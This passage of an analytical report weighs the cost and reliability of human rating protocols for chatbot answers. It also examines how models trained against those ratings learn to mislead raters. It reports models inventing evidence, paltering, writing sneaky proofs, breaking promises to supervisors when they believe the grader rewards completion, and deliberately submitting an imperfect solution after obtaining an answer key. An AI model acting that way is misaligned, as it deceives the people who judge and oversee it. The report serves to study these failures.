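Comparing two chatbot answers can help raters catch a factual error when the answers disagree about that fact. If one answer names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, raters can see which fact to check. If both say the Eiffel Tower is made of steel, comparing them doesn't expose the error, and raters may choose based on style. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) says the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

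No published experiment appears to have had people judge the same plain and polished chatbot answers both side by side and one at a time. Presentation can still affect scores when people rate items separately, since the economists in Feld's experiment gave edited papers higher scores without seeing the originals. The results from the clinicians who gave both preferences and safety scores don't show whether the format changes the effect of presentation, because one judgement could have influenced the other.

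A direct test would pair a correct answer to each question with a wrong one, and the wrong answer would come in a plain and a polished version that make the same claims. Researchers would randomly assign raters to compare two answers, score one at a time, or score two shown together. They could pay raters for being right, much as Bohnet and colleagues paid participants according to how well the worker they chose later performed.

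The main result would be how much polishing the wrong answer raises its win rate against the correct one, with tied scores counting as half a win. Suppose polish raises that rate from 25% to 45% in comparisons and from 35% to 45% in separate scoring. Polish would then have half the effect in separate scoring, but polished wrong answers would win just as often as in comparisons, and plain ones would win more often. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects would take about 700 judged pairs for each combination of format and style, or nearly 3,000 in all. The hybrid would add about 1,400.

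## What stricter rating costs in rater time

Stricter protocols usually take longer, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick ratings and fewer careful ones. Extra ratings average out random error, but not a bias that raters share.

The error of an average has both parts:

$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{number of ratings}}$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation of single ratings, and the formula assumes that raters' random errors are independent.

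Suppose two models are equally accurate but one writes more polished answers, so unbiased raters would prefer each model half the time. Under a one-minute protocol, raters prefer the polished model 60% of the time, a bias of 0.10. Under a careful five-minute protocol, they prefer it 54% of the time, a bias of 0.04. If each vote is scored as 1 or 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 under both protocols.

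| Rater time | Quick ratings | Squared error | Careful ratings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 25 | 0.020 | 5 | 0.052 |
| 119 minutes | 119 | 0.012 | about 24 | 0.012 |
| 500 minutes | 500 | 0.0105 | 100 | 0.004 |

With 25 minutes of rater time, the quick protocol has the lower squared error, because five careful votes are too few to give a precise estimate. The two protocols have equal error near 119 minutes. After about 149 minutes, the careful protocol is more accurate than any number of quick ratings, because the quick protocol's squared error can't fall below 0.010.

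The break-even point depends on how much bias the extra time removes. If the careful protocol only cut the bias to 0.08, it would need about 278 minutes to break even, and if it left the bias at 0.10, it never would. Developers buy far more than a few hours of rating, so by this calculation any protocol that reduces the bias is worth the extra time. For most of the remedies described so far, nobody has measured whether they reduce it. A reward model also needs examples from many kinds of prompt, and careful rating covers fewer prompts for the same money.

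### Time and pay per judgement

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters took just under 60 seconds on average to choose between two short chatbot replies. Explaining the choice aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a collection of preference data for training reward models, rating a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes.

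Longer material takes longer to judge. Raters for *PlaylistEval* (2026) compared answers about long videos. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess AI-written legal documents, either by comparing two or by scoring one against a list of criteria. The work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, takes the longest of the three to judge. Experts from the same occupation graded work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal briefs.

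| Judgement | Typical time | Hourly pay | Cost of one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | not given | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Two answers about long videos | 7 to 11 minutes | $8.23 | about $1.00 to $1.50 |
| Two legal documents compared | 1.9 minutes | $125 or $1,000 | $4 or $32 |
| One legal document scored on criteria | 4.7 minutes | $125 or $1,000 | $10 or $79 |
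| Two pieces of professional work | over an hour | not given | not given |

The lawyers' rates are estimates of what their time was worth, because some worked for free. *GDPval* used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, at about an hour each, so grading one model took about 2,000 expert hours. At $125 an hour, that would cost roughly $250,000.

Pay varies even more than time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a contractor first paid experienced raters of Google's AI products $28 to $32 an hour and later hired others at $18 to $22. PYMNTS' *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour in October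 2026 for lawyers to teach and grade models. Four extra minutes per judgement cost $1 at the survey's median wage and about $27 at the lawyers' top rate.

A protocol that looks careful can still give raters too little time. Many of the surveyed workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most, but the complaint matters because a rater in a hurry has to judge by what is visible at a glance.

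Careful rating will probably take more time as models improve. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project, or 30 when comparing two. These limits were feasible because the agents' work often had glaring errors. According to the paper, evaluation will likely take longer as the work gets closer to what a client would accept.

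### When the quicker protocol seems better

The legal study appears to show that careful scoring isn't worth the extra time. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each document to be excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while their scores on the criteria matched it only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long.

But the better documents were nearly always longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than them. Twelve of the lawyers compared 300 such pairs. The excellent documents won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% in the original ones. The researchers note that length may reflect real quality in legal work, so not all of the drop is necessarily bias. They also acknowledge that comparison may have been quick partly because the lawyers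 used shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

The timings support that suspicion. Judging by the reported differences in length, the three documents for a task probably came to more than 4,000 words, which would take about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A lawyer working at the median pace made all three comparisons in under six minutes. The follow-up repeated only the comparisons, so it can't show whether scoring on criteria would have been less influenced by length.

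Extra time doesn't guarantee better ratings either. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters used an interface that let them highlight matching words. Rating took longer, and agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The task had also changed from picking the best summary to ranking several, which may explain the fall.

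### What raters actually read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read while choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The interface blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed which words a rater had read and for how long. The researchers paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which averaged 356 words including the prompt.

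Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They seldom skipped words at the beginning of a reply, but skipped more and more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the reply they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise the weaker reply early and stop. Stopping early is a sensible way to save effort when the weakness is plain from the start, but raters who do so can easily miss a false claim in the last paragraph and give a polished opening more influence than it deserves.

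In 54% of cases, raters went back to something they had already read, most often the reply they went on to choose. Of those who went back, 74% looked at their chosen reply last, perhaps to confirm the decision. A rater testing the decision would have had more reason to return to the other reply.

Time on the page was a poor sign of care. Raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), and more of them went back and forth between the replies. Hard pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something, but their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, because the pairs had no established right answer. Reading through a moving window may also have changed how people read.

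A longer time limit alone would therefore not make raters read an answer to the end. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. They did not test this, and it would add time to every judgement.

### Checking less

Raters can save time by applying a strict protocol to only part of each answer. If an answer has 20 claims and raters check five at random, the work falls by three quarters. The estimated share of wrong claims is still accurate when averaged over thousands of answers, so this method suits a developer who wants to compare two models. It suits training data less well, because there the verdict on each answer matters and a partial check can easily miss an answer's only error. The claims must be chosen at random, since raters would probably pick the ones that are easiest to check.

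Other savings come from changing the rating task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), marking good and bad passages as well as choosing the better answer took only 9% longer than choosing alone. For *PlaylistEval*, a model found the moments in each video that were relevant to the question, so raters didn't have to watch the whole video. However, they would have had no easy way to notice any relevant moments that the model missed.

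A developer can also have raters judge every answer quickly and send only the doubtful ones to the strict protocol. But whether an answer seems doubtful depends partly on how it is written. Suppose 200 answers are wrong, 100 of them polished and 100 clumsy, and quick raters doubt 80 of the clumsy ones but only 20 of the polished ones. Then 80 polished wrong answers never reach the strict protocol, compared with 20 clumsy ones.

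| | Polished and wrong | Clumsy and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to strict raters | 20 | 80 |
| Approved without a strict check | 80 | 20 |

Even if the strict raters make no mistakes, 100 wrong answers get through. Polished answers made up half of the errors at the start and make up 80% of those that remain, so the filter removed most of the clumsy errors and kept most of the polished ones. If a model were trained on the approved answers, polish and error would occur together more often in its training data than before. The same can happen when a model judge does the first pass.

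The remedy is to also send the strict raters a random sample of the confidently approved answers. If quick raters also doubted 100 correct answers, they approved 800 answers in all. A strict check of 80 of these would find about ten errors, from which the developer could estimate that quick raters missed roughly 100. The whole procedure would take about 2,400 rater-minutes at the earlier timings, compared with 5,000 for rating everything strictly. The sample would be large enough to alert the developer to the problem, but checking it would remove only about a tenth of the missed errors.

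### Correcting many quick ratings with a few strict ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small strict sample to correct the average of a large quick one. Every answer gets a quick rating, G, and a random few also get a strict rating, H. With N answers in all and n in the strict sample, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - G_j)$$

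The first term is the average quick rating, and the second is the average difference between strict and quick ratings of the same answers. Suppose quick raters prefer the polished model in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. In a random 200 of these, quick raters prefer it 61% of the time and strict raters 55%. The corrected figure is 0.60 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.54. The true figure in the earlier example was 0.50. Because the method treats the strict ratings as the truth, it leaves the strict protocol's bias of 0.04 in place.

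The strict sample can't be tiny. If the two protocols disagree on 20% of comparisons, a correction based on 200 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.03. With 30 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.08, which is larger than the bias the correction is meant to remove. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes correcting a model judge's grades on hundreds of outputs with tens of expert gradings. A sample that small would probably miss a moderate bias, though it could expose a large one.

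Quick ratings also have to be good enough to justify their cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of answers to rate strictly:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H} \cdot \frac{D}{\text{Var}(H) - D}}$$

Here c is the rater time each kind of rating takes, and D is the average squared gap between the two ratings of an answer. For yes-or-no votes, D is the share of answers on which the two ratings disagree. If a strict rating takes five minutes and the other kind takes one, votes split evenly between yes and no, and the two ratings disagree on 5% of answers, the developer should rate about 22% of answers strictly. The squared error would then be 28% lower than if all the rater time went to strict ratings.

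That advantage disappears once disagreement reaches about 11%. The paper's own cut-off is 21% here, but it assumes that the developer pays for the quick ratings either way. Two of OpenAI's contractors disagreed on 27% of comparisons using the same protocol, so one quick human vote will often be too noisy to help when a strict vote costs only five times as much. The method helps more when strict ratings take an expert an hour, or when the developer averages several quick votes or gives them less weight.

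In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. By mixing strict ratings with less strict ones, they needed only about 40% of the budget that strict ratings alone would have taken. But models supplied both kinds of rating, and each strict rating consisted of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Mixing also helped in another test, where people supplied the strict ratings by judging whether answers were correct and supported by their source.

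Strict raters can also check doubtful answers more often without biasing the estimate, provided that every answer has some chance of a strict rating and each correction is divided by that chance. If a confidently approved answer has a 5% chance of selection, each error found in that group counts 20 times. If the group contains 80 polished wrong answers, strict raters would find about four, which gives an estimate of 80, but finding two or six would give 40 or 120. If the chance were zero, they would find none, and no formula could correct for the missing errors. This method also depends on predicting where quick ratings go wrong, and those predictions were far from perfect in these tests.

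Like style control, the correction adjusts only the average, so a reward model trained on the quick votes still learns to favor polish. *Skywork-Reward-V2* extends careful human work by having people verify fewer than 500,000 preference pairs and curating tens of millions more automatically. The paper credits human verification with most of the improvement in its reward models. Automatic curation that builds on human verdicts can copy any bias the verifiers share.

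## Whether the protocols hold when a model is trained against them

Most of the studies described so far tested a protocol on answers from a model that had never trained on the protocol's ratings. Training on those ratings changes the answers that raters see next. A protocol that halves false approvals at first may reduce them less once the model has learned which bad answers raters still approve.

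### Three premises

Training can exploit a protocol only if raters using it still approve some errors. Complete checking, such as comparing a sum with an answer key, leaves no such errors. The errors that remain under other protocols matter less when they are random. If a rater approves a wrong answer by clicking the wrong button, nothing in the answer predicts the mistake, so the model can't learn to cause it.

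The next premise is that training leads the model to exploit the errors. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces occasionally, so some of those must exploit the errors. Exploiting them must also be an easier way to raise the score than getting more answers right. The premise also fails if the developer stops training early or penalises drift heavily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and the model's behaviour then drifts, in this case towards uncritical agreement with users.

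The last premise, that a stricter protocol loses its advantage during training, doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose training raises the false approval rate from 40% to 65% under a loose protocol and from 25% to 40% under a strict one. The strict protocol now performs worse than it did in its original test, but its advantage has grown from 15 percentage points to 25.

### A small model of selection

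A simple calculation shows when the lead grows and when it disappears. Let each answer's score be

$$\text{score} = C + wP$$

where C is the quality of its content, P is how appealing its presentation is, and w is how much presentation sways the rater. Among the untrained model's answers, C and P are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Someone generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Compared with choosing on content alone, the share of the possible improvement in content that this achieves is

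$$\text{content's share} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 s^2}}$$

where s is the spread of presentation, which starts at 1. The table assumes that a strict protocol cuts w from 1 to 0.3, and that training may then let the model vary its presentation five times as widely.

| | Loose protocol (w = 1) | Strict protocol (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained answers (s = 1) | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Presentation varies five times as widely (s = 5) | 0.20 | 0.55 |

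The best of 16 answers, chosen on content alone, would beat the average by about 1.77 standard deviations. The strict protocol selects answers that beat it by 1.69 at first, but by only 0.98 once presentation varies more widely, which is still much better than the loose protocol.

The result is less favourable if training amplifies a kind of persuasion that the strict protocol doesn't weaken. Suppose selective evidence sways raters with a weight of 1 under both protocols, and its spread grows from 0.2 to 2 while the spread of presentation stays at 1. Content's share then falls from 0.70 to 0.41 under the loose protocol and from 0.94 to 0.44 under the strict one, so the strict protocol's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.03. How long a gain lasts therefore depends on whether the protocol weakens the cues that training can amplify, or only the ones that researchers thought to test.

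The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions, raters whose weights never change, and training that works like picking the top answer from a wide range. The fivefold increase is illustrative rather than measured. Training may also widen the range of content. If the spread of C doubled, the strict protocol's share would recover from 0.55 to 0.80. Raters may lose patience with extreme presentation, which would limit what a model could gain from it.

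*Reward over-optimization* means optimizing an imperfect score so hard that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Here, quality can stall but not fall, because content (C) and presentation (P) are independent. Quality can fall when the two compete, for example when a model fills a short answer with reassuring phrases and leaves out a warning.

### Training against human approval

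Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with human raters, using two small, now-obsolete models. Llama 2 answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. A DeepSeek model wrote Python programs, and each program counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average.

The team trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers to similar questions, and another predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. The team had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This approximated the raters reasonably well, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts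 of different raters.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students then judged answers to 250 questions per task. The answers came from before and after training, and the judges didn't know which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

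| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) compares the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. In the setup with verdicts on similar questions, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. Greater leniency can't explain that, because about half of the answers were correct, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong only about half the time.

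The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the comparison could be misleading. Suppose a model starts with 40 wrong answers in 100 and raters approve 16 of them. Training then corrects the obvious mistakes, leaving 15 wrong answers, of which raters approve 9. The false approval rate rises from 40% to 60%, although raters approve fewer wrong answers.

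Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters didn't cause the increase.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. It made up economic statistics when asked about open-access journals, and a rater agreed with the wrong answer because of them. Its programs were also harder to read than the untrained model's, so raters relied more on their own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one.

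The raters already had several of the safeguards this report describes. They could see the source passage, judged correctness rather than overall preference, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. After they practised on ten examples, the team dropped 10 of its 45 readers and 10 of its 20 students for poor or careless work. But these safeguards applied only to judgments of the finished models, not to the rewards used to train them. The experiment shows that a trained model's answers can get past such safeguards, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from ratings collected with them.

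### Whether the training setup was at fault

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The answering model received only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these openings as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When they re-ran the original training, the model settled on one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

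They then repeated the training with Arena votes as the reward, but gave both models the full passages and used the newer Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference.

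In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly cuts long inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Many paid raters do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. Without the passage, that model couldn't find the answer, so persuasion was nearly the only way to raise its score.

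The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. But the critics ran no human study, so whether their corrected model would mislead people less is still unknown. It still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The critics also didn't re-run the programming task, where they found a milder version of the same flaw, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

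Stricter protocols can have the same weakness that the dispute exposes. Raters may open every source, but a reward model that reads only the finished answer has to predict what they found from the answer alone. Training then favours answers that look as if they would pass a source check. To keep the benefit of the raters' checks, the developer would need to give the reward model the same sources, reference answers or lists of claims that the raters used.

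### Where the remaining errors would collect

Each protocol makes some errors easier to catch, so a model trained against it would tend to produce more of the others. The table gives predictions based on how each protocol works.

| Protocol | Errors likely to survive training |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | False claims that sound plausible in any style, and slips that the rewriter silently corrects |
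| Hidden confidence and citations | Doubtful claims stated flatly, with precise figures that suggest knowledge |
| Separate scales | Errors in answers that make an expert impression, which raises the correctness score too |
| Claim-by-claim judgement | Unstated omissions, and true claims in a misleading order |
| Reference answers | Wrong answers that follow the reference closely, and errors on points it doesn't cover |
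| Source checks | False or one-sided claims with genuine quotations behind them |
| Warnings and training | Persuasion that raters haven't learned to recognise |
| Comparing two answers | Errors that both answers share |
| Scoring one answer | Errors that only a second answer would have exposed |

A claim-by-claim protocol would be vulnerable to what *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's three benchmarks, paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims all became more common. A rater checking a list of isolated claims could catch many of the unverified ones but would miss paltering, because each statement is true.

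An automatic correction has already caused a similar shift. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty on long answers made their model more confident and less accurate. Combining protocols could block more of these routes. For example, a source check used with a list of points that an answer must cover would catch both invented evidence and omissions. But each added check takes rater time, and together they will still miss some errors.

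Some kinds of error may do less harm than others. A medical answer that omits a rare side effect is usually less harmful than one that invents a dose. A developer should therefore measure how many errors raters approve and how harmful those errors are.

### Training on better judgements

Wen and colleagues came close to testing whether training would still make wrong answers more convincing if a protocol could catch every error. They rewarded their models for true correctness instead of imitated human approval, and people judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than they had with imitated approval. For the passages, the explanations became unconvincing and often left raters unsure. For the programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This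 supports the case for stricter ratings, though no real protocol catches every error.

GopherCite came closer to ordinary practice because its reward model was trained on ratings that required supporting evidence. Raters checked whether the evidence supported each answer but mostly didn't check whether the answer was true, and training improved support but not truthfulness.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to train a reward model to ignore presentation. A language model rewrote answers to be better or worse on one quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learned to score the better version higher. Its training also included pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties, to teach it not to reward differences in style. It kept its advantage over ordinary reward models when choosing the best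 answer from larger sets, which are more likely to contain an answer with a rare stylistic feature that raises its score. However, the study used no human raters, and choosing among existing answers is a milder test than training, which can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

### Answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers whose errors are easy to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. The model became accurate but began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. Training a model against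 a perfect check of the final answer can thus make the rest of its text harder for people to judge.

Their remedy trains two models in turn. A small *verifier* learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a larger *prover* writes solutions. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains again with the new solutions added to its examples.

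The paper sets out two requirements, which restate this report's two error rates for a hostile author. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, so it makes no false rejections. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is much stricter than a low false approval rate on an ordinary batch of answers, and closer to what a protocol needs if a model will be trained against it.

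Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and correct much more often, though less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single error in translating a word problem into an equation. The researchers tested the sneaky solutions on people in a pilot that they say may have been flawed.

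The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to attack it, including some that earned reward only for being convincing. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, while those with a thousandth could still be fooled until the fourth. This evidence comes from model judges, but it suggests that a protocol can hold up better if the developer keeps collecting judgements of the newest answers, because a reward model can't learn about new tricks from ratings of older answers.

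Under a different reward, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to advice or open-ended questions.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another translate the fixed solution into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy didn't fall and the solutions seemed clearer, but the researchers left tests with people for future work. The translator resembles a neutral rewriter, so someone would still have to confirm that it preserves the solver's mistakes.

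A proof in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) suggests that the tax may be hard to avoid within a single model. It shows that when a model reasons in text before answering and earns reward when a program confirms the answer, limiting how strange the reasoning becomes also limits the expected reward. Using separate models as solver and translator may avoid this limit for the text people read, but not for the reasoning itself.

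### Models that aim at the grader

A model could also learn something more general than a set of tricks. It might form beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training.

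They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

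| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so its good behaviour depended on that belief. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences in programming style more, even over users' preferences.

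These graders scored coding and similar tasks, so the results don't show that models trained on human ratings tailor their answers to their raters. If they did, a stricter protocol would make a model behave better wherever it expected a careful check, but the model could also learn which topics raters examine closely and bluff on the rest. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise such a model while it predicts the grader correctly, because its answers earn the same reward as honest ones. They also cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that got hold of an answer key and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, since a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

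The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so both results can be right.

In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reasoning about reward is more likely to win out when training covers more diverse tasks, because it works on all of them. If this holds for real models, mixing several rating protocols would keep a model from succeeding everywhere by exploiting a single weakness, but it could also encourage the model to work out what each protocol rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help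 test this.

More encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training on good judgements can therefore have broad benefits. But a model skilled at pleasing graders would also do well on many benchmarks, so we can't tell from high scores alone whether the training produced beneficial traits or that skill.

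### An experiment that trains on each protocol

Researchers could test whether a protocol's advantage lasts by training several copies of one model, each on ratings from a different protocol. Every protocol would get the same amount of rater time, so a strict one would yield fewer ratings. Another copy would train on established correct answers, to show what near-perfect judgement could achieve. Each reward model would receive the same evidence as its raters.

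At several stages of training, raters would judge the answers without knowing which copy of the model wrote them. These would be new raters, because those who supplied the training ratings might have grown used to the model's habits. Some would use the protocol used to train the copy, to test whether the model has learned to get past it. Others would use one common protocol for every copy, to compare the copies fairly. Specialists with plenty of time would then classify the errors that raters had approved, to test whether they are concentrated where the table predicts.

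The researchers would report both error rates at every stage, along with the total number of wrong answers that raters approved. They would also compare the same questions before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, so that fixing easy mistakes wouldn't make the model look worse.

Detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 25% to 35% takes about 330 judgements of wrong answers per protocol at each stage. With four protocols, four stages and as many correct answers as wrong ones, the total is about 10,500 judgements, or some 530 hours at three minutes each. Judging every copy under the common protocol as well would roughly double this. Collecting the training data would take longer. The smaller of Wen and colleagues' two sets of ratings had 8,525 entries, and collecting that many at five minutes each would take about 710 hours for a single protocol.
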